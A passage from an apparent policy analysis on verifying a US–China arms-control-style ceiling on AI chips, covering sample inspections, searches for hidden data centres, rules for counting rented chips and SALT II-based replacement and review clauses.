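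SALT II also required each side to report reductions and replacements at least twice a year. That would be far too slow for chips, since at Nvidia's current rate of production, half-yearly figures could be out of date by 11 million H100-equivalents. A registry of serial numbers, updated whenever a chip changes hands or moves, would work better. Neither side would want to show a rival where all its chips were, so each could deposit a sealed list and open only the entries that inspectors picked.

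Existing records are a poor basis for counting chips. American export files show what companies have shipped over the years, not what a site holds now (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). Chips smuggled into China make counting harder. Epoch AI's tally of alleged diversions and missing chips is equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025, though most of the allegations are unproven in court. Chinese owners would be unlikely to declare such chips if the declaration could be used as evidence against their suppliers. The US government might have to promise not to use declarations that way, which would be unpopular with the officials who enforce the export controls.

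### Checking a sample

Inspectors don't need to examine every declared chip. If a share $q$ of the entries is false and inspectors check $n$ chips at random, their chance of finding at least one false entry is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q$ at 1 percent and 300 checks, the chance is 95 percent. The size of the fleet barely changes the number of checks needed. Reaching 95 percent would take 258 checks for a fleet of 1,000 chips, 298 for an all-B300 fleet of 263,000, and 299 for an all-H20 fleet of 6.67 million. A country with many weak chips is therefore not proportionally harder to inspect.

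But 1 percent of the chips can conceal very different amounts of compute, depending on the fleet. If 1 percent of a full fleet of Ascend 950s were really chips as strong as B300s, the owner would have about 65,000 H100-equivalents more than it had declared. If 1 percent of a full B300 fleet were really Rubins, the excess would be about 13,000. To have a 95 percent chance of catching an excess of 10,000 in either fleet, inspectors would need about 1,950 checks among the Ascends and 400 among the B300s. Both numbers are manageable, but the fleet of weak chips needs more checks if the parties care about the amount of hidden compute.

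*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) reaches a similar result for inspectors looking for traces of one forbidden training run. A run of a given size occupies a smaller share of a larger fleet, so the sample has to grow with the fleet. A ChinaTalk article on enforcing the American chip ban estimates that 5,000 random inspections a year would give over 90 percent confidence that nobody was smuggling chips on the scale of a supercomputer. By the formula above, that many checks would probably find at least one false entry if there were about 1,400 among 3 million chips.

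These percentages hold only if the owner can't predict or influence which chips are chosen. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends that inspectors name chips by their unique identifiers, at short notice and at random times. Avellar and Grunewald suggest having the owner send the chosen chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. Under a treaty, a jointly run depot might be more acceptable. The burden on the owner would be small. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of faults, and at that rate the owner of a full fleet of Ascend 950s would already be replacing nearly 9,000 a year.

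Inspectors need to check more than serial numbers. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors alleged that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had shown inspectors dummy servers with replacement labels after the real servers had gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to confirm that equipment works and, where they can, to have the powered-on chip prove its identity with a cryptographic key. In a mixed fleet, inspectors should also measure each chip's memory speed and its arithmetic speed in each number format, because a genuine label can be attached to the wrong type of chip.

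### Looking for undeclared chips

Inspectors who sample a declared list learn nothing about chips that aren't on it. Avellar and Grunewald write that the International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme partly because of its early reliance on inspecting facilities. The agency then began to consider everything it could learn about a country's nuclear activities.

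Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider the search for hidden chips the part of verification most likely to fail. Satellites can usually find a data centre that draws 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100-equivalents, by the paper's estimate) because its cooling plant is large. A site a tenth of that size can use the same kind of chillers as a hotel or a supermarket. The 10-megawatt threshold depends heavily on one image classifier, which found every site in its sample above that level and missed all four below it, so intelligence agencies may well do better. However, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would go undetected if a government deliberately hid it.

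The mix of chips changes those figures. Satellites detect heat and buildings, not computing power, and a B300 uses much less electricity per H100-equivalent than an H20, so the side with the more efficient chips can hide more compute in a site of a given size. That side would usually be the United States, so China has as much reason to want a thorough search as the United States does.

Scher and Thiergart would put most of the effort into following chips from the factory instead of looking for secret data centres. If inspectors track every new chip, they only have to search for those that existed when the treaty began, though there could be many of these. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, but about a million would still be unaccounted for. *Verifying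 Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise predicts that large clusters would be known and monitored under an agreement, while small secret ones might escape detection.

### Settling disputes

Even records kept in good faith contain mistakes. If clerks had recorded 1 percent of a fleet's chips incorrectly, 300 checks would find three errors on average, and a treaty that counted each one as a violation wouldn't last long. Under SALT II, such questions went to the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials discussed ambiguous cases, worked out how to dismantle weapons and maintained the agreed figures.

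A chip commission would do the same work and also handle disputes over chip ratings. It could send a disputed chip to a laboratory that both sides had approved, and count all chips of that type at the higher rating until the result came back. This would give the owner a strong reason to hand the chip over quickly. But the higher rating would have to come from a test or a published specification, or either side could use up room under its rival's ceiling with invented claims. If inspectors found repeated errors that all favoured the owner, the commission could order a full count of the site.

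### Whose ceiling a chip counts towards

A chip can be owned in one country, located in a second and used from a third. The table shows which country's total would include the chip if the treaty counted by owner, by location or by user.

| Case | By location | By owner | By user |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American company runs its own chips in the Gulf | Neither | United States | United States |
| A Chinese company rents American-owned chips in Malaysia | Neither | United States | China |
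| A Chinese company rents Malaysian-owned chips in Malaysia | Neither | Neither | China |
| A Chinese company rents American-owned chips in Texas | United States | United States | China |

Counting chips by location is the easiest method to inspect, but either side could escape its ceiling by building abroad. Counting by owner would stop American companies from doing that, but China could still rent chips from third countries without limit. Counting by user is the fairest measure of who benefits, but users change by the hour.

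The parties could combine the three:

> An accelerator counts towards the total of the Party whose companies own it, wherever it is located. If a third country's companies own it, it counts towards the total of the Party in whose territory it is located. When a Party's companies rent accelerators, every 8,760 H100-equivalent hours in a year add one H100-equivalent to that Party's total and subtract one from the total of any other Party towards which those accelerators count.

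A rented chip counts toward the renter's total according to the share of the year's 8,760 hours it is rented, so a chip rented all year counts in full and one rented for three months counts as a quarter. The rule would need a minimum size to spare small customers the paperwork, and it shouldn't cover people who only buy a model's answers. The treaty should also copy Article XII of SALT II, in which both sides promised not to get around the limits through other states.

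The choice matters most to China. Its fleet would just fit under a ceiling of 3 million H100-equivalents if the count excluded chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Zakaria estimates that they rent about a million, so including them would put China over the ceiling by about that much, unless the new American rule against such rentals had already ended them.

Checking rentals is possible but untested on this scale. Cloud companies already record who uses which chips for billing, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates those records as usable now, although each company sees only its own customers. Avellar and Grunewald describe audits of the capacity cloud companies provide as novel and of medium effectiveness. Malaysia or a Gulf state would also have to let the auditors in, and a treaty between Washington and Beijing wouldn't bind those countries.

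### What is ready, and what works for Chinese chips

Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that the United States could introduce for chip exports within about a year. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 mechanisms by how developed their engineering is. The first two columns combine their findings. The last column lists what each method would need to cover chips that China makes for itself.

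| Method | Readiness | What Chinese-made chips would require |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Usable now | China's consent to foreign inspectors |
| Inspection by live video | Partly established, easier to fake | The same consent, and cameras both sides trust |
| Registry of chips | Near-term | Serial numbers from Chinese factories |
| Random return of chips | Untried, expected to be effective | A registry and a joint depot |
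| Location check by signal delay | Near-term, with an early prototype on the H100 | Secure keys in Huawei's chips, and trusted servers near Chinese data centres |
| Factory monitoring | Usable now for spotting new plants, near-term for tracking output | Access to Chinese processor, memory and packaging plants |
| Meters inside the chip | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 more to spread | A meter design that both countries' makers adopt |

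A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer means the chip is near the server. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Nvidia is developing such a check for its Blackwell chips. Location checks work only once a chip is installed and connected, so they can't locate chips in transit or in a warehouse.

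Many of these tools depend on American leverage. An exporter can require buyers to answer location checks as a condition of sale, and American officials can refuse the next licence if a buyer won't cooperate. An Ascend chip that goes from a Chinese factory to a Chinese data centre never passes through that system. American inspectors would need Beijing's permission at each step, and Beijing would want the same access to American plants and data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse how the two countries would check each other's domestic enforcement.

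They consider tracking new chips technically sufficient today because so few companies make the essential parts, mainly TSMC, ASML and the three big HBM makers. China's supply chain, built around SMIC and CXMT, is also narrow for now, so inspectors would have few plants to cover. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes inspecting factories to confirm that they make no more than a set number of chips, or only authorised designs.

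Inspectors at those plants would have to count working parts at the end of the line. Counting only wafers could give a badly wrong total, because CXMT's reported yields range from 20 to 30 percent, and the same number of wafers could produce 50 percent more working parts at the top of that range than at the bottom. Outside estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by a factor of four, which suggests that outsiders can verify little without entering the plants.

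Ansari argues that hardware checks don't have to be impossible to defeat. A state with good laboratories could break into some of its own chips, but probably not thousands. The aim should be for tampering to leave marks that an inspector can find. By that standard, on-site inspection and a registry could support a first agreement. Many older chips in both fleets lack the security features that remote checks need, so physical visits would remain necessary for years.

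### The objection that AI can't be inspected or capped

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, call it a category error to apply arms control's methods of counting and capping to a technology as general as AI. They argue that countries compete through GPU-hours (the working time of AI chips), trained models, engineers and electricity, and "None of these are amenable to inspections or ceilings." The same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, and an inspector would find no change in inventory.

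They also expect China to cheat while American law holds American companies to the rules. As evidence that current controls leak, they cite a fraud case in Singapore over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review of tenders in which at least eleven Chinese entities sought access to such chips through cloud services. They would rather have the United States and its allies deny China chips, tools and know-how without a treaty.

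Scher and Thiergart disagree with Dodge and Hochberg about inspection. They write that inspectors, given access, could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. They concede that most of the methods they surveyed need years of research, but argue that physical access can often substitute for them. GPU-hours are also easier to cap than Dodge and Hochberg suggest, because a fleet of one million H100-equivalents can't supply more than 8.76 billion H100-equivalent hours in a year. Dodge and Hochberg's example of the legal brief and the phishing campaign is a good argument against treaties that restrict what people do with AI, but a ceiling on chips doesn't depend on telling those uses apart.

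They are right that no inspector can count talent or copies of a model, and a chip ceiling would leave both unlimited. A country with better engineers would get more from the same total compute. But their own policy needs some of the tracking they doubt, since they want export controls to cover chips that buyers already have. Export controls don't require Washington to limit its own fleet in return, though, so it loses less when chips get past them.

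Cheating is the more serious part of their case, and how much it matters depends on the size and purpose of the ceiling. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state might conceal a site of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents. That is 10 percent of the example ceiling, about 3 percent of a ceiling of 3 million, and 0.3 percent of one of 30 million. One such site could defeat a ban on large training runs, but a cheating state would need many, all kept secret, to upset the balance between two large fleets.

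## Replacing chips without upsetting the balance

A ten-year treaty would outlast most of the chips that were in the two fleets when it began. Fleets that were equal at signature could become unequal as their owners bought newer chips, even if neither government cheated. The clause therefore needs a rule for which chips may replace which. How much the rule matters depends on which chips Huawei and Nvidia release next.

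### What Huawei and Nvidia plan to release

In September 2025 Huawei scheduled the Ascend 950PR for early 2026, the 950DT for late 2026, the 960 for late 2027 and the 970 for late 2028, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei Unveils Three-Year AI Chip Roadmap as Nvidia Faces Setbacks in China* (2025). DIGITIMES's *Huawei's Ascend 950PR debuts with nearly 3x H20 performance* (2026) reported that the 950PR came out on time.

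UDN's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (2026) reports that Huawei began offering the 950DT through its cloud in August, ahead of schedule. But Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said the large 950DT systems meant for training were still in testing, and volume supply was due around the turn of the year. Some recent buyers have to wait until the second half of 2027.

The 960's date changed the most. An April slide from Huawei (2026) put it in the last quarter of 2027. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reported that by September the company had split it into two chips and moved the first three quarters earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* gives the new specifications, which the table shows converted using the highest-TPP rule and the example ceiling.

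| Chip | Planned release | H100-equivalents | Bandwidth of a full fleet (exabytes a second) | Memory of a full fleet (petabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | Early 2025 | 0.79 | 4.1 | 162 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 0.51 | 7.9 | 284 |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 1.01 | 9.5 | 284 |
| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | 2.03 | 1.2 | 95 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.54 | 4.1 | 81 |
| Ascend 980 (preliminary) | 2029 | 7.09 | 5.4 | 54 |
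| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | 8.86 | 2.5 | 33 |

The 960DT is the chip most likely to upset a compute ceiling. The 970 reads its memory faster, but its 4-bit speed makes each chip count for so much more toward the ceiling that a full fleet of 970s has no more memory bandwidth than a full fleet of 910Cs. This comparison depends on the number format used to rate the chips. If the parties rated them at 8 bits, a full fleet of 970s would have 7.9 exabytes a second of bandwidth.

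These are release dates, and large deliveries may come much later. Huawei admits it can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, according to Tom's Hardware. It announced a 950DT system of 8,192 chips, but the one it showed in July had 1,024.

The densest racks of Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's successor to Rubin, have reportedly slipped to 2028, according to Epoch AI. Feynman, the generation after that, should also arrive in 2028 and will reportedly stack layers of processor silicon. Nvidia is also cutting the memory planned for next year's flagship chip because memory is scarce and expensive.

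### Three rules for replacement

Suppose China replaces a full fleet of 910Cs with 960DTs, and the United States replaces a full fleet of B300s with Rubins. The table shows each fleet's compute in millions of H100-equivalents and its bandwidth in exabytes per second.

| Rule | China: compute | China: bandwidth | United States: compute | United States: bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before replacement | 1.00 | 4.1 | 1.00 | 2.1 |
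| Chip for chip | 1.28 | 12.2 | 2.33 | 5.8 |
| Equal compute | 1.00 | 9.5 | 1.00 | 2.5 |
| Within a sublimit of 6 exabytes a second | 1.00 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 2.5 |

Chip-for-chip replacement is the easiest rule to check, since inspectors only have to see one chip leave for each one that arrives. But it puts both sides over the ceiling and gives the United States almost twice China's computing power. It also rewards whoever owns the most weak chips. China's estimated 1,495,000 H20s count as 224,000 H100-equivalents, and replacing them one by one with 960DTs would raise that to 1.5 million. A state that expected this rule would have reason to buy cheap, weak chips before signing.

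If each side replaces its chips with new ones of equal total compute, both stay at the ceiling. China would get 987,500 960DTs for its 1,266,000 910Cs, and its bandwidth would still more than double, while American bandwidth would rise by only 18 percent.

Under the third rule, each replacement must also stay within every sublimit. China could replace about 454,000 of its 910Cs, a little over a third of the fleet, with 354,000 960DTs before it reached the bandwidth sublimit. Once the 960PR was available, China could replace the rest too, with a final fleet of 573,000 960DTs and 207,000 960PRs that would fill the ceiling and just meet the sublimit. China would have to accept slow memory for about two-fifths of its compute. It could complain that the sublimit doesn't constrain an all-Rubin fleet, but it would still have more than twice the American bandwidth.

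This rule is the best of the three, and it would also ease the problem of China's existing H20s. If China replaced all of them with 960DTs of the same total compute, it would need only 221,000 chips, and their combined bandwidth would fall from 6.0 exabytes a second to 2.1. Ordinary replacement could therefore bring China under a sublimit that its present fleet exceeds. But those 960DTs would need about 64 petabytes of fast memory, nearly three times what Epoch AI's estimates imply Chinese makers will supply to Huawei this year.

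### Which SALT II rules would work for chips

SALT II generally permitted modernisation and replacement, but with several restrictions. Each side could test and deploy only one new type of light land-based missile, according to the treaty text on the American Presidency Project. A missile counted as new if it had a different number of stages or kind of propellant from existing types, or if its length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (the weight of the warheads and related equipment it carried) differed from theirs by more than 5 percent. Each side had to freeze the new missile's design after its 25th test launch or its last launch before deployment, whichever came first.

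Allowing only one new type would work badly for chips, because Huawei alone plans four between 2027 and 2029, and American officials would have to choose between Nvidia, Google and Amazon. The definition of a new type is more useful. The parties could treat a chip as a new type if its TPP, memory capacity or bandwidth differed by more than 5 percent from a listed chip's. The H200 and H100 would then have separate entries, as would the two versions of the B300. The parties shouldn't also allow a 5 percent margin when counting chips toward the ceiling, because a full fleet of chips 4.9 percent faster than their listed figure would exceed it by 49,000 H100-equivalents.

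SALT II also banned the conversion of launchers for light missiles into launchers for modern heavy ones. For chips, "heavy" could mean more than 5 terabytes a second of bandwidth for each H100-equivalent:

> No Party may replace an accelerator below this figure with one above it.

China could then replace H20s with 960DTs, because both are above the line, but it couldn't replace 910Cs with them. A bandwidth sublimit controls the same danger and leaves China more choice, but the ban is easy to write and would be a reasonable fallback if the parties couldn't agree on a sublimit.

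The rule on missile silos gave their owners more choice. Either side could enlarge a silo's internal volume by up to 32 percent, by making it wider, deeper or both. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so if its diameter grows by a share $a$ and its depth by a share $b$, the limit is

$$(1+a)^2(1+b) \le 1.32$$

An owner could make the silo about 15 percent wider or 32 percent deeper. An agreed interpretation also barred larger increases in either dimension, so nobody could make a silo shallower to widen it further.

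A chip version of SALT II's limit on silo growth could let a fleet's compute or bandwidth grow by 32 percent, or each by a smaller amount. With compute already at the ceiling, all the growth would go into bandwidth. The 910C fleet could then have 5.3 exabytes a second of bandwidth but the B300 fleet only 2.8. The rule would preserve whatever gap existed at signature, so a common sublimit is fairer. SALT II measured growth from the silo's original size, which it defined by date. That detail is still worth copying in any growth limit, because without a fixed baseline, three successive increases of 32 percent would add 130 percent.

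### Retired chips and the pace of conversion

Under SALT II, a weapon counted toward the treaty's limits until its owner had dismantled or destroyed it. Owners had four months to remove excess land-based launchers, six months for submarine launchers and three months for bombers. A retired chip should likewise count toward the compute ceiling until inspectors certify its destruction or a third country registers it after a sale.

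If owners had to destroy old chips before installing new ones, parts of their data centres would stand empty. The allowance of 143,000 H100-equivalents for stored chips could cover old chips awaiting destruction after their replacements are installed. If a party replaced 200,000 H100-equivalents a year and each old chip waited four months for destruction, about 67,000 H100-equivalents would be in storage at any time.

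The 200,000 figure, a fifth of the example ceiling, would also be a sensible yearly limit on replacement, since it matches a five-year life for chips. SALT II used a vaguer limit, barring either side from building more than a "normal construction schedule" would allow and defining normal by each country's past or present practice. A similar rule wouldn't restrain chipmakers, whose normal practice is rapid growth. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output will nearly double in 2026.

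With the yearly limit, China's switch from 910Cs to 960DTs would add about 1.1 exabytes a second each year, so it would take nearly two years to reach the sublimit. The delay matters most for properties that negotiators failed to limit, because the other side would have time to notice a problem before it spread through the whole fleet. The cost is that companies would have to run less efficient chips for longer. A replacement clause might read:

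> A Party may replace accelerators if its fleet stays within the ceiling and every sublimit throughout. A Party whose fleet is above a sublimit at signature may make only replacements that bring the fleet closer to that sublimit. Replacements may not exceed 200,000 H100-equivalents a year, and unused allowance lapses.

Without the last condition, a party could save up its allowance for five years and then convert its whole fleet at once.

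### Who prices a new chip

The exchange-rate formula lets the parties set a chip's value mostly by measurement, but they still have to decide when to measure. In 2025 Huawei announced that the 960 would perform 4,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* (2025). At that speed, it would count as 1.01 H100-equivalents. A year later the company doubled that speed for the 960PR, which would count as 2.03. A Chinese planner who had expected room for 987,500 of these chips under the ceiling would have room for half as many.

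The commission that settles disputes could give each new chip a provisional figure, based on the highest speed its maker has published. Inspectors would then pick perhaps 25 chips from the production line to test, and the highest result would become the permanent figure. Neither government should have a veto, because it could use one to keep a rival's newest chip out of service. If the commission hasn't agreed on a permanent figure within, say, 60 days, the owner could install the chip using the provisional one.

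The commission would still have to judge some cases. For example, Huawei's new chips use the company's own number formats, HiF8 and HiF4, and the commission would have to confirm that these count as 8-bit and 4-bit formats.

### When better algorithms raise the value of the same chips

Better algorithms let the same chips do more without changing the count of H100-equivalents. If they halved the compute needed for a given result every year (a made-up rate), one million H100-equivalents would, after five years, do what 32 million could do at the start. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a limit on training compute wouldn't pause AI development, because data and algorithms would keep improving. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict some AI research as well, and to allow changes to their training thresholds after the agreement takes effect.

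New algorithms are less likely to undermine a ceiling meant only to keep two rivals level, provided that both rivals gain equally from them, which they may not. Epoch AI suggests that new algorithms could reduce the need for memory bandwidth. That would make chips with slow memory, such as the 960PR, more useful and reduce the 960DT's main advantage. The bandwidth sublimit might then be stricter than necessary.

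Software for one maker's chips could also improve faster than software for another's. DeepSeek recently published its code for running models on Ascend chips. UDN reports that Chinese media compared DeepSeek's results with Nvidia's published ones and found the Ascend 950DT slightly faster than an H200. The 950DT counts for only half as much toward the ceiling. The results are weak evidence because they come from different tests, but they would still give American negotiators a reason to ask that the 950DT count for more.

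The draft exchange-rate clause bars lowering a chip's figure because of software, and it should bar raising it too. A higher figure could put a state over its ceiling overnight, even if it had bought no new chips. Lowering the ceiling to offset better algorithms would be no easier. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every year, both sides would have to scrap half their chips each year.

### A fixed term, reviews and conditions for relaxing limits

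Finke compares ways to relax or end a cap on training compute that NATO's members and China had signed, and grades each on four qualities. Two of these are accuracy, which means that the limits loosen when the risk from AI has really fallen, and sovereignty, which means that states keep enough control over their own policy.

| Basis for relaxing or leaving | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
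|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Progress in safety research and society's preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |

The grades are Finke's own judgements. None of the eight cases in the paper's survey of earlier treaties sets specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

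The five-year term would suit a chip ceiling because negotiators can't test their sublimits on chips much beyond 2029, when Huawei's published roadmap stops. The main drawback is that companies could prepare for the limits to end, for example by building data centres to fill as soon as they did.

Finke's safety conditions suit a parity clause less well. Progress in safety research is a good reason to permit larger training runs, but it doesn't make either government more willing to let its rival pull ahead. A new chip is a more likely reason to change the clause, and it may arrive earlier or later than negotiators expected when they scheduled a review. Negotiators who relied on Huawei's April slide, for example, might have planned a review for late 2027, more than half a year after the 960DT's new date.

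The parties could therefore hold a review every two years, and an extra one whenever a maker announced a chip that would exceed a sublimit if used for a full fleet. The 960DT would trigger an extra review but the 970 wouldn't. Changes should apply only to chips bought afterwards, unless both sides agreed otherwise, so that a review couldn't force one side to scrap chips it had bought within the rules.

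SALT II let either side withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. Finke suggests four months, because the fastest recent construction of a major AI data centre took about that long. That reasoning fits the United States better than China, which is short of memory chips and would need years to build more factories for them. At 2026 rates, Nvidia would make over 7 million H100-equivalents in four months and Huawei about 290,000. No realistic notice period would let China catch up, but a longer one would keep the United States under the ceiling for longer, so China would have reason to ask for at least the six months in SALT II.
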